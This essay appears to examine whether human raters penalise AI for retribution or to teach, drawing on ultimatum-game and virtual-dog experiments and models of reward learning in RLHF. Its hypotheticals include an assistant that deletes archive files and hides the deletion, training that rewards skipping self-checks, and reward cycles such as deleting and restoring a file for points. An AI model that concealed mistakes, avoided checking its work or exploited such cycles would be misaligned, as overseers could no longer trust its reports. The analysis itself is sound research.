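*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports that most earlier experiments with the ultimatum game found that people accept more unfair offers from an AI than from a person, although one found that they accept fewer. The majority result suggests that people don't think machines especially deserve punishment, since that belief should make them reject an AI's unfair offers more often. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) similarly found that people who thought they were playing against an AI made more economically rational decisions, which for a responder would mean accepting low offers. These results fit the Zurich experiment, in which people punished a trustee less when a computer had made his choice for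 him.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found a slight difference in the other direction. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant. In the ultimatum game, people demanded at least 4.17 on average when ChatGPT made the offer and 4.12 when a person made it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.027) but only about 1% of the demand.

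Differences elsewhere in the experiment were larger. People trusted a human partner 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62% of the time. They also cooperated less with ChatGPT (49% against 56%) in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the other down but both do better if neither does. Participants said they considered the AI less trustworthy and cared less about equality when it decided, which explains these results better than a wish to punish partners for letting software decide for them. In the trust game, people chose whether to trust before the partner had done anything to them. People were also not significantly less considerate when the partner had chosen to hand over the decision than when ChatGPT had taken over at random. Dvorak and colleagues also found that reciprocity, the tendency to repay kindness or unkindness, did not explain the losses.

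The money in that experiment belonged to the person ChatGPT represented. Rejecting ChatGPT's offer therefore hurt that person, and even a retributive rejection might have been aimed at them. By contrast, a rater who marks down an answer usually takes nothing from anyone.

### Choices that train an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool have come closest to studying retribution in AI training. In their 2023 experiments, people recruited through Prolific played 24 rounds of the ultimatum game as responders. Their partner was an AI in half of the rounds and another participant in the rest. In each round, the partner offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair.

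In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. In every round, a picture of a webcam reminded them of the training. The 103 people in the control group heard nothing about training. The people training the AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group did (t = 2.62, p = 0.01), but the two groups treated fair offers alike. The difference on unfair offers works out to a Cohen's d of about 0.36, which is between a small and a medium effect.

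These trainers had a selfish reason to reject unfair offers, since they would later meet the AI and a more generous one would pay them more. A second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people who trained an AI that only other participants would meet. Another 127 trained an AI for themselves, and 101 served as controls. Both those who trained the AI for others (t = 4.99, p < 0.001, Cohen's d about 0.7) and those who trained it for themselves (t = 4.67, p < 0.001, d about 0.6) rejected more unfair offers than the controls. The two training groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.69), although a modest difference could go undetected in groups of this size.

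A rejection can be a sensible way to teach an AI that makes offers. Suppose that the AI learns how often people accept each offer and then chooses the offer that earns it the most on average. Its expected earnings are

(10 − x) × p(x)

where x is the offer in dollars and p(x) is the share of people who accept it. If 80% accept $2 and 90% accept $4, the AI expects $6.40 from offering $2 and $5.40 from offering $4, so it offers $2. If only 50% accept $2, its expected earnings from that offer fall to $4.00, and it does better by offering $4. The AI has no concern for fairness in either case. Responders have made the unfair offer unprofitable, and everyone who later meets this AI gets a larger share.

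Telling people about the training changed the consequences of a rejection but not what a stingy partner deserved. Someone who rejects $2 only because the partner deserves to lose the other $8 has the same reason to do so whether or not an AI is learning. Retribution alone therefore cannot explain the extra rejections in the training groups. They are better evidence that people cared about consequences and, in the group that trained the AI for others, apparently about consequences for strangers.

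Retribution, if there was any, is more likely to explain the rejections that the control group also made. Like responders in ordinary ultimatum games, people in that group gave up money with no AI to train, but the 2023 experiments were not designed to separate retribution from other possible motives.

Two details support the view that trainers were teaching. Participants treated offers from people and offers from the AI about the same, which suggests that trainers were using each round to show what a fair split looks like rather than singling out the AI for punishment. In the second experiment, trainers also rejected more $4 offers than the controls did. A $4 share of $10 is hardly insulting, but rejecting it makes sense for someone who wants to teach a strict standard. The first experiment did not show this difference, so the second detail is only weak evidence.

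### Other explanations for the extra rejections

The webcam picture, which the control group never saw, may have made the trainers feel watched. In the Chinese experiment with the ballot box, people rejected more low offers when someone was watching them. The trainers' extra rejections might therefore reflect a wish to look principled, with no thought for what the AI would learn.

Treiman and colleagues suggest that people who trained a fair AI for others may also have assumed that others were doing the same for them. That would make their motive less generous, but they would still have been acting with consequences in mind.

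The stakes were tiny. Participants received a bonus of 5% of their earnings from one randomly drawn round. Rejecting $3 therefore cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, which had a 1 in 24 chance, so the expected cost was less than a cent. People could act on a wish for fairness, a passing irritation or a taste for revenge at almost no cost. Other experiments have found that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake. The trainers' rejections are therefore weak evidence of how much anyone would sacrifice to make an AI fair. However, the low stakes make the trainers more comparable to raters, who usually lose no money by giving a low score.

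Participants also did not know how the AI would learn from them. Treiman and colleagues mention that it could have learned to maximise its own reward, to make fair offers or to minimise the participants' reward. If it learned to minimise their reward, rejecting a $2 offer would reinforce that offer, because the rejection left the participant with nothing. A trainer who penalised the AI to improve it could therefore make it worse. Raters are often in the same position, because they see the answer they are rating but not how their rating will change the model.

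Treiman and colleagues predict that people would punish the AI more if they knew it was trying to maximise its own rewards. Such a change would be evidence that people adjust their penalties to what they expect the penalties to achieve.

### After the training has stopped

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of the same kind. Again, people changed their choices to train an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. When the researchers invited them to play again and told them their choices would no longer train an AI, people who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit.

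People kept giving the penalties after the purpose that seemed to explain them was gone. These penalties look retributive by the test that a retributive penalty stays the same when its expected effects change. But habit explains why the experience of training an AI should matter, whereas what a partner deserves does not, since a stingy partner deserves the same treatment from a former trainer as from anyone else. Alternatively, training made people think harder about unfair offers and judge them more severely, in which case they may have come to believe that stingy partners deserve to lose their share.

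A penalty can ignore consequences without being retributive. Suppose a rater spends a month marking down answers that invent references, and the developer then changes the system so that it can cite only documents it has retrieved. If she keeps marking down every answer with an unfamiliar reference, she may just be continuing a routine that used to be useful. Reminding her of the change would probably stop a habitual penalty but not a retributive one.

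*Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Washington University in St. Louis' account of this research, notes that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives or strategies. Kool, one of the three researchers, said there that the experiment may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he added. That would count against the interpretation that trainers were deliberately teaching the AI. But the control group should have the same natural tendency, so something about the training must have strengthened it, even if the trainers did not work out what the AI would learn.

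### When a rejection teaches the wrong lesson

In the 2023 experiments, a rejection could serve both retribution and teaching. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated these two purposes in three experiments in which the AI would learn to respond to offers. Some participants were told that they were training an AI that would later respond to their own proposals, or to those of other participants.

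Suppose a participant is offered $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she gets $2 now and teaches the AI to accept such offers, so in the later session she can propose the same split to the AI and keep $8. If she rejects, she gets nothing now and teaches the AI to turn down her low proposals later. Accepting earns her more in both sessions. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, rejecting meant giving up money now for a fairer AI later.

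Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train AI. They draw on a common theory that people have two ways of processing information, one fast and automatic, the other slower and more deliberate. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* applies the theory to this game. On this account, the fast response to an unfair offer is to reject it, and it takes some thought to see that accepting pays better.

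This is the best evidence so far that people penalise without regard to what an AI will learn, but the abstract reports only that participants rejected unfair offers, not how often trainers did so compared with the control group. People also reject unfair offers in ordinary ultimatum games, so equal rejection rates in the two groups would reveal little about training. They would suggest that the prospect of a more profitable AI did not lead people to accept more offers, which would fit retribution, habit or inattention. If the trainers rejected more often, they were probably trying to teach the AI something, even at their own expense.

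Participants may have wanted to teach the AI to insist on fairness. An AI that turns down low offers pressures people to make better ones, and a participant might consider that a good result even though it reduces her own earnings. The researchers measured consequences in money, but someone who gives up money may still care about other consequences. A person can also decide after long thought that an unfair offer is not worth taking, so a rejection need not be intuitive.

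Kindness to other participants is least able to explain the case where the AI would meet them. In the 2023 experiments, a trainer who rejected low offers helped the people who would later receive the AI's offers. In 2025, the other people would be making offers to the AI, and an AI that rejected their low offers would leave them with less. A trainer who cared about their earnings should have accepted low offers. The trainers may have overlooked this, since it takes several steps to work out, or they may have cared more about what they considered fair than about anyone's earnings. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary what the AI learns and check that people have understood it.

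### From a bargaining game to a rating

None of these experiments studied people whose job is to rate a language model's outputs, or users who press a thumbs-down button, and nobody appears to have measured retribution in either group. Ungless and colleagues say there is little research on the wish to punish AI. They suggest that AI systems could use people's scolding and ridicule as negative feedback for training, but leave open whether people would accept this as an outlet for their wish to punish.

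Bargaining games are therefore a substitute, and they resemble rating in some ways. A responder decides whether something another party has produced is good enough and, in Treiman's experiments, knows that an AI will learn from the decision. The 2023 and 2024 results are good evidence that this knowledge can change people's choices, even when the benefit goes to others and the cost is small. Paid raters know that their work is meant to improve a system, so they very likely think at least sometimes about what it will learn.

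The comparison with raters is weaker for retribution. A responder who is offered $2 out of $10 is the victim of the unfair offer, and this was true even of the participants who trained an AI for others, since they were also rejecting offers made to them. A rater is usually more like the Zurich punishers who saw someone else cheated, so Treiman's responders may have been more inclined to retribution than a typical rater.

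In another respect, the game may underestimate retribution. A responder has to give up money to punish, so a few people who would like to punish may decide not to, even if it would cost them only a few cents. A rater can give the lowest score for free, and may even find that easier than working out whether a milder score would teach the system something better.

Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game also differs from voting in a pairwise comparison. A rater who wants to punish the assistant that deleted part of the archive has to favour the one that tidied only half of the folder. Players in the ultimatum game never have to reward a second partner to punish the first, so rejection rates cannot show how often raters would favour one answer to punish another.

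The game also gives people much less to judge. Everyone can see that $2 is less than half of $10, whereas an answer can be accurate but rude, or helpful but careless with instructions. Treiman and colleagues caution that their findings extend only to situations that resemble the game, and that in many real settings people disagree about what is fair. Professional raters usually have written instructions for such cases, which probably leave less room for retribution.

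Users who press thumbs-down are closer to the responders in one way, because the answer was meant for them and may have wasted their time. A user who lost an afternoon to a wrong answer has more reason to be angry than a rater who spent five minutes reading it. But users may not know whether anyone will train on their feedback, and a thumbs-down from someone who expects no effect could be retribution, a complaint to the company or just venting. Some users do consider what a system will learn from them but want bad consequences. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

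## Negative feedback as a message to the learner

A penalty that stays the same whatever it achieves may be meant to tell the wrongdoer what was wrong. Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues raised this possibility about research on how people punish, because the punishers could expect the wrongdoer to find out about the punishment and may have wanted to tell him something. When people play a game only once, researchers have traditionally interpreted punishment as retribution, because there is no later round in which the offender could behave better. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* questions this inference, since a punisher may still want to re-educate the offender, which would help whoever he meets next.

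In the archive case, a rater may vote against the transcript to tell the assistant that it should have left the archive alone. She cares about what the assistant learns, which is a consequence of her vote. Her penalty can still look indifferent to consequences if the assistant learns from it in a way she doesn't expect.

### How a learner can profit from its mistakes

Suppose an owner is teaching her dog to walk up a garden path and into the house. She gives it −0.5 when it steps off the path, +1 when it steps back on, and +1 when it enters the house, which ends the session. The dog is on the path, one step from the door, with nine steps left in the session.

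These marks are easy to understand as messages to stay on the path and go inside. But a dog that wants as much reward as possible can earn more than the 1 it gets for going straight in. If it first steps off the path and back on four times, each loop earns it −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and it enters the house with a total of 3. Researchers call this kind of loop a positive reward cycle. With no limit on the number of steps, the dog would earn the most by never going in.

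A dog that considers only immediate rewards would not follow this loop. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually multiply a reward that is one step away by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A dog deciding whether to leave the path then values the loop at −0.5 + γ, which is positive only if γ is above 0.5. If γ is 0, the dog counts only the −0.5 penalty and stays on the path. The owner could also remove the incentive to loop by making the penalty for leaving larger than the reward for returning, or by giving no reward until the dog is inside.

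### What people do when they train a virtual dog

Psychologists have often assumed that rewards and punishments from other people work through the same learning mechanisms as rewards from the environment, as Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) note in *Social is special*. If teachers assume this too, they should avoid positive cycles, or at least remove them once a learner starts to exploit them. Teachers who use rewards and punishments as messages have no reason to avoid them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues used this difference to test the two theories in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

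In their first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. Each person saw 24 dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1), through doing nothing (0), to a few treats (+1). The researchers also asked which mixtures of shocks, scoldings and treats a dog would like. They counted a loop through the garden as a positive cycle only if the person's own answers implied that the dog would gain from it. The responses of 36 of the 39 people contained at least one positive cycle. On the longest loop, along the path and back through the garden, a dog would have earned 1.20 on average.

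The communication theory predicts that people will reward correct steps and punish incorrect ones. Fifteen participants did roughly that. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Neither theory had predicted this. These participants may have wanted to teach the dogs where they were allowed to walk before teaching them where to go.

A follow-up with 80 participants tested whether people use shocks and treats as incentives but scolding and praise as messages. Half of the participants could give only physical rewards and punishments, and the other half could only scold or praise. Almost the same number produced positive cycles in each group (36 of 40 and 35 of 40, respectively). The participants seem to have used shocks for the same purpose as scolding.

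Good teachers might start with generous praise and withdraw it later, eventually removing the cycles. To test this, the researchers had 41 people train a single dog programmed to improve regardless of the feedback. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days of game time, people gave it roughly half as much praise for the steps along the way as they had at first, but still about 0.43 per step. The dog's total for the long loop had fallen to 0.19, not significantly different from zero.

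In the last three experiments, each with 180 people, the learners actually learned from the feedback. One version replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy. Some of the learning algorithms maximised reward, while others treated the feedback as evidence about which actions the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but the reward-maximisers completed the task much less often because they kept collecting praise along the way. The task itself was not too hard for them, since simulated teachers who gave rewards only for entering the house taught every type of learner. The human teachers did not reduce their praise for intermediate steps any more when the learner was exploiting it than when it was not.

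Participants believed their bonus depended on the learner's later performance, so they had a reason to want their feedback to work. They persisted with it when it was failing, probably because they misunderstood how the learner learned. A rater who keeps giving a penalty that does not help may be making the same mistake.

However, these experiments are better evidence about praise than about penalties, because the cycles arose mainly from rewarding intermediate steps too generously. People also have little reason to want retribution against a virtual dog that walks through a flowerbed. The results make communication a serious alternative explanation for penalties that people give without regard to their effects, but they do not show that communication explains penalties for deliberate wrongs.

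### Teachers who expect a short-sighted learner

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at what teachers expect in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*. Their virtual dog started next to the door of its house, and people had to teach it to go home from any of four tiles in a row. They first had to lure it away from the door, which meant punishing moves they would later want it to make. The researchers recruited 791 people and varied how much the dog valued future rewards.

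People successfully taught the most short-sighted dogs (γ = 0) in 47% to 51% of attempts, but the most far-sighted ones (γ = 0.9) in only 22% to 25%. An ideal teacher could have taught all of them equally fast. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume a learner will respond to the latest feedback in a predictable way, without planning for later rewards.

Learners that treated feedback as a signal about the action had success rates of only 26% to 33% here, which seems to conflict with the earlier experiments. However, one of these learners differed from the most successful dogs only in how fast it updated. It averaged all the feedback for an action, whereas those dogs gave 90% of the weight to the latest feedback. Slow updating is a disadvantage when the teacher has to reverse an earlier lesson, so the low success rate does not show that people had stopped using feedback as a message.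 In both studies, people seem to have aimed their feedback at the action they had just seen.

Some participants could also preview how each mark would change the dog's preferences. The preview did not significantly raise their success rate, but it helped successful participants finish slightly sooner. Showing raters what their penalties do may therefore not be enough to make them choose better ones.

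### Three ways to interpret "bad"

A learning algorithm can treat "bad" as a low reward, as a label on the action, or as a comparison with what the learner usually does. Researchers had built systems on each interpretation before it became common to train chatbots on human ratings.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict how much reward a human trainer will give for each action. It chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, without adding up rewards over future steps. This prevents positive cycles, though Ho and colleagues point out that it also prevents useful generalisation to future actions.

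Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013, treats feedback as evidence about whether the action was right. Suppose the learner starts out undecided about an action and assumes that the trainer is right 80% of the time. After one "bad", the probability that the action was right falls from 50% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%

and after a second "bad" it falls to about 6%. The learner doesn't try to collect praise, so it has nothing to gain from repeating a mistake in order to correct it.

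Strategy-aware Bayesian learning, which Loftin and colleagues described in 2014, accounts for differences in how trainers give feedback. Some trainers praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others punish mistakes and ignore correct actions. Silence from the first kind of trainer suggests that the action was wrong, whereas silence from the second suggests that it was right.

COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats feedback as a comparison between the action and the learner's current behaviour. Suppose an answer is worth 6 on some quality scale. If the learner's answers currently average 4, the trainer should give it +2. Once the average rises to 7, the same answer should get −1. This would explain why people gave the virtual dogs less praise as they improved. A trainer who consistently applied this standard would eventually stop praising routine good behaviour,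 but Ho's participants were still praising it after seven perfect days.

Current methods combine parts of these interpretations. According to Metz and colleagues, pairwise comparisons are now so common that people often use "RLHF" to mean learning from preferences. The rater therefore compares answers, often from the same model, but the training algorithm treats the resulting scores as rewards to maximise. Many algorithms also subtract the average score of several answers to the same prompt. This compares each answer with what the model currently tends to produce, much as COACH does. But standard reward models do not model why a particular rater gave a low mark. Metz and colleagues cite surveys that criticise current methods for modelling people too simply.

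A chatbot that receives one score for a complete answer can't collect extra rewards by repeating a cycle of actions, but the risk returns when developers score an agent's individual steps. If an assistant gained one point for every file it restored and lost half a point for every file it deleted, it could earn points by deleting and restoring the same file repeatedly. A rater who gave those scores might only have meant that deleting was wrong and restoring was right.

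### When the learner misreads the penalty

A learner that treats feedback as a message has to assume something about the person who sent it. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) give an everyday example in *How to talk so AI will learn*. If Alice says that she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she did not eat all of them, because she would have said so if she had. His conclusion depends on his idea of how Alice chooses her words, and if that idea is wrong, his conclusion will be too.

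Suppose that a rater penalises the archive transcript purely as retribution. She thinks the assistant was right to restore the files, but she would have given the same low mark if it had left them deleted. Her mark therefore contains no information about whether restoring the files was right. A learner that treats the mark as an 80% reliable verdict on every step will lower its confidence in the restoration from 50% to 20%. A second retributive rater's mark will lower it to 6%, even though both raters approved of the restoration.

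Retribution can also distort what a learner infers from the size of a penalty. If one answer gets −1 and another −4, a learner that treats penalties as messages may infer that the second was much further from what the rater wanted. But a retributive rater may have thought both answers were equally far off and the second was more blameworthy, for example because the assistant had ignored an explicit warning.

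The opposite mistake is to treat a message as retribution. Suppose a developer notices that raters penalise deletions even when the user lost nothing, decides that these raters are being punitive, and discards their marks. If the raters were trying to teach the assistant to leave archives alone, the developer has thrown away warnings about a mistake that could be serious next time. A learner that assumed low marks measured blame could make a similar error. It might try to seem less blameworthy, perhaps by apologising more, while continuing to delete files.

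Words can make the intended lesson clearer than a low mark alone, which neither tells the learner what to do nor explains what was bad. Sumers and colleagues compare instructions, which tell the learner to take a particular action, with descriptions, which tell it what makes actions good or bad. In their simulations, instructions worked better when the learner had only one choice to make under supervision, and descriptions worked better when it had to act alone in many new situations. For example, the instruction "leave this folder alone" protects only that folder, but the description "deleting backups is very harmful" also applies to folders the rater has never seen.

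### When the learner already understands

Someone who penalises a learner to send a message should see less point in the penalty if the learner has already understood the message or cannot receive it. A retributive penalty should stay the same in both cases, because neither changes what the learner did.

Teachers change their feedback as learners improve. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player collected objects and the other, who could see what the objects were worth, sent chat messages after each round. Early on, teachers tended to explain which objects were valuable. As the learners' scores rose, teachers switched to simple evaluations such as "good job", and when scores dropped in the sixth round, they explained more again. The learners were people who had done nothing wrong, so the experiment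 shows how teaching adapts to understanding, but not whether penalties shrink as learners improve.

*Punishment* reports experiments on whether people treat punishment as an incentive or as communication. The results suggest that a message can sometimes replace the penalty. People expected punishments that only communicated disapproval to work as well as ones that imposed a loss on the offender, and in some situations they preferred disapproval alone. A rater who mainly wants to communicate should therefore be content to write "do not delete archives" if she knows that the assistant will learn from the comment, whereas a retributive rater would still want to give the low mark.

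A person who wants the offender to understand may still be punishing for retribution. Ho and colleagues cite experiments in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that he had understood the punishment as a message. They may have wanted to change his behaviour, or thought that he deserved to hear their condemnation. Like a teacher, a punisher with the second motive might give up on an offender who could never understand the message. But she might still punish one who already understood what he had done, even though a teacher would have nothing left to teach him.

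Someone who punishes an offender who will never find out, as many of the punishers in Zurich did, is not trying to tell him anything. Someone who punishes only offenders who will find out may want to teach them or to express deserved condemnation. To tell which, we would have to see whether she still punishes an offender who has already learned the lesson.

If an assistant repeats a mistake after a penalty, a teacher may conclude that it did not understand the message and penalise it more heavily. A retributive rater may do the same because she considers a repeated offence worse. The two predictions differ only when the evidence of understanding comes from something other than the behaviour being rated, for example if the developer shows the rater that the current version already leaves archives alone and then asks her to rate a transcript from the old one.

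A penalty that stays the same after the assistant has understood could still come from a rater who follows a fixed rule or reports how good the old answer was. In *Undoing harm*, Mott and Solomon also distinguish punishments that seek to harm the person from punishments directed at the action, but a rater has to use the same low mark for both. A penalty that disappears once the assistant has understood is easier to interpret, because neither retribution nor a fixed rule would give the rater a reason to drop it.

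## What a retributive penalty does to the reward model and the trained behaviour

The same rating has the same effect on training, whatever the rater's motive. Retribution therefore changes the trained system only when it changes which answers raters mark down, or by how much, compared with concern for consequences.

### A model of a rating

Suppose that a rater values each answer at

s = −h − ρb

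Here h is the harm she expects from the answer, b is 1 if the answer contains something she blames the assistant for and 0 otherwise, and ρ (rho) is the weight she gives retribution. If ρ is zero, only harm counts. The formula is illustrative. Nobody appears to have estimated ρ for real raters, the numbers below are invented, and the formula leaves out other things raters care about, such as style.

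In answer A, the assistant deletes part of the archive, restores it and reports both steps. The rater sees a small risk that a file came back damaged, so h = 0.2, and she blames the assistant for the breach it admits, so b = 1. In answer B, the assistant says only that the folder is tidy, and hides a deletion that nobody has repaired. The rater can't see the deletion, but she knows that answers this terse often leave one out, so she expects more harm (h = 1). She assigns no blame (b = 0) because she can't point to a specific fault.

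Without retribution, A is worth −0.2 and B is worth −1, so by the Bradley–Terry formula she picks A with probability 0.69. A retributive penalty of ρ = 1.5 lowers A's value to −1.7 and the probability to 0.33. Her preference flips at ρ = 0.8, which is the difference in expected harm between the two answers.

A reward model trained on many such choices will score A about 0.8 points above B in the first case and 0.7 points below it in the second. The policy that best balances high scores against staying close to where it started gives each answer a probability proportional to

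starting probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the reward model's score and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. With equal starting odds and β = 0.5, A's share ends up at 0.83 without retribution and 0.20 with it. Optimisation has exaggerated the raters' preference, since they still picked A a third of the time but the trained assistant produces it only a fifth of the time. The starting point matters too. An assistant that began by producing A nine times out of ten would still produce it 69% of the time after the retributive training.

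Raters will not all have the same ρ. If one in five has a ρ of 1.5 and the rest have a ρ of 0, A gets 62% of the votes and its share after training is 72%. More than half of the raters would need to have a ρ of 1.5 for B to win a majority.

The example depends on the rater not blaming B. If she found out about the hidden deletion, she would probably blame B more than A, because B adds a cover-up to the breach. Setting b = 2 for B raises the probability that she picks A to 0.91 when ρ is 1.5, so retribution would then favour honesty. Retribution favours B in the example only because the rater blames what she can see, so penalising visible faults can make them less visible. Ignorance can also favour B without any retribution, since a rater who suspects nothing and expects no harm from B will pick A only 45% of the time even if ρ is zero.

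### When the penalty does nothing

Suppose the rater compares A with answer C, in which the assistant reports the deletion but leaves the files deleted (h = 0.6, b = 1). The difference between their values is

(−0.2 − ρ) − (−0.6 − ρ) = 0.4

and she picks A with probability 0.60 whatever ρ is. Both answers contain the breach she blames, so the penalty cancels. A rater who is harsh on every answer has no effect on a pairwise comparison, however angry she is.

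The penalty also cancels when the developer adjusts the policy. If every possible answer to a prompt loses the same 1.5 points, every probability shrinks by the same factor, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one reverses the change.

The same thing happens in methods that subtract the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. Li and Shi (2026) note in *RLVP* that a group produces no update when all its attempts receive the same reward. If the assistant deleted archive files in every attempt and lost one point each time, it would learn nothing from the penalty.

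If all the attempts are otherwise equally good or bad, a penalty on one of them is the only thing the system can learn from. Many implementations also divide by the spread of rewards within the group, so a lone penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as a lone penalty of 1. A mild retributive habit could therefore strongly affect training on very hard or very easy tasks, where attempts tend to fail or succeed together.

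### When the penalty spreads

A penalty that lowers the scores of all answers to one prompt equally can still affect how the reward model scores answers to other prompts. Suppose raters score single transcripts from 1 to 5, and in one batch of tasks a software fault makes some deletion unavoidable. Every honest transcript reports a deletion, and retributive raters give them all low scores. This doesn't change which transcript is best for any of those tasks, but the reward model has to predict the low scores from the text, and a phrase such as "I deleted" may be the easiest predictor. If the model relies on that phrase in a later task, it will lower the score of an answer that reports a deletion but not of one that leaves it out, although no rater has compared those two answers.

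Comparisons in which only one answer reports a deletion could teach the reward model to score such reports lower. If both transcripts report a deletion, the penalty applies to both and cancels out, so the reward model could not learn this from comparing them.

Reward models do learn incidental features in this way. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained one reward model on pairs in which the preferred answer happened to be longer and to contain more hedges, such as "perhaps". Training raised the correlation between the difference in two answers' scores and the difference in how much they hedged from almost nothing (0.07) to 0.26. The researchers suggest this may be why the model still scored harmful answers higher 9.5% of the time, since the harmful answers in the test set hedged more.

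Long tasks allow the penalty to matter in another way, because the assistant's earlier actions affect whether it ends up in a situation that attracts blame. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it has deleted something by mistake, and it can check its work before finishing. If it checks and finds a mistake, it repairs the damage and reports it (h = 0.2, b = 1). If it doesn't check, a mistake goes unnoticed (h = 1, b = 0). The expected values are

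checking: −0.3 × (0.2 + ρ)

not checking: −0.3 × 1

Without retribution, checking is worth −0.06 and not checking is worth −0.30. With ρ = 1.5, checking falls to −0.51 and becomes worse than not checking. Once the assistant has found a mistake, the penalty doesn't affect which report is best, because every honest report carries the same blame, but the assistant can avoid that blame by not checking.

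### Penalties that leave the best behaviour unchanged

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards and penalties leave the best course of action unchanged in every environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out their result. Let x be the situation before a step and x′ the situation after it. The extra reward F must have the form

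F(x, x′) = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ (the Greek letter phi) assigns a fixed number, called a potential, to each situation. Researchers call this potential-based shaping.

It works because the potentials cancel over the course of a task. The learner gains a situation's potential on entering it and loses the same discounted amount on leaving it. If the potential at the end is zero, only the potential of the starting situation remains. All courses of action from the same start therefore gain or lose the same total, so their ranking doesn't change. For the same reason, a learner can't gain extra reward by going round in a loop the way the virtual dogs did.

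A penalty for discovering a mistake can be potential-based only if the assistant later gets the points back. Suppose the situation "mistake found" has a potential of −1.5, every other situation has a potential of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The assistant loses 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 points when it finds the mistake. When it finishes the task on the next step, it gains 1.5 points, which are worth 1.35 after discounting, so it has no reason to avoid checking.

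A retributive rater doesn't give the points back, because she thinks the assistant still deserves to lose them. Her penalty can therefore change which behaviour is best, as it did for checking. *Robusta* (2021) states the theorem this way: for any extra reward not of this form, there is some environment in which the best behaviour with the extra reward is not the best without it. In other environments the penalty may be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result to describe every change to a reward that preserves the best behaviour in a given task.

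The theorem compares behaviour with and without the extra reward, so applying it to RLHF takes some care. Bahrpeyma notes that when a learned reward model replaces the original reward, as in RLHF, there may be nothing to compare with. In the rating model, −h can serve as the original reward, but a real reward model produces a single number that already combines harm and blame.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a penalty should leave the best behaviour unchanged. Li and Shi point out that the theorem identifies safe signals but gives little guidance on which ones are useful. If the original reward left out something important, such as the safety of the user's files, a developer would want the penalty to change what the assistant does.

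### What reward models learn from ratings

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured how much particular features raise or lower a reward model's score. They used 160,800 human comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and refusal. The researchers then estimated a weight for each feature, much like the weight ρ on blame, and added a constant for each pair to account for whatever its two texts had in common.

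One version of a small open reward model was trained on these comparisons, and another was trained only on other data. Other things being equal, the version trained without the comparisons scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, while the version trained with them scored harmless texts 2.09 points higher. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 without the comparisons to 0.81 with them, so the model still rewarded eloquence, which the dataset was not designed to teach.

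Even after this training, the reward model scored the answer people rejected above the one they chose in 26% of pairs. In 8% of pairs, the earlier version had scored the chosen answer higher but the later version did not.

Some of these mismatches probably come from the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice 86% of the time when both versions also agreed with it, but only 34% of the time when both disagreed. It found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, and when Revel and colleagues read pairs themselves, they often could not tell them apart either. This pattern could come from raters who penalised answers for reasons unrelated to help or harm, tired raters choosing between near-identical texts, or two language models making the same mistakes.

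The 26% is therefore not an estimate of retribution, and it may leave out the most damaging kind. If most raters shared a punitive habit, the reward model would learn it, and there would be little mismatch between its scores and their labels.

Revel and colleagues also had another language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by three percentage points. When rewording made the preferred answer sound less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to scoring the other answer higher rose by about 13%. A report of a mistake usually sounds less positive than a report of success, so it could score slightly lower for its tone alone.

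### Doubts, refusals and admissions

*The Polite Liar* (2025) claims that raters penalise answers that refuse or admit uncertainty, and that language models therefore learn to sound confident. But in *SEAL*, training on human choices made the reward model favour refusals. That dataset was partly about avoiding harm, and refusing a harmful request is often the right answer. Raters may well treat a refusal to help with an ordinary question differently.

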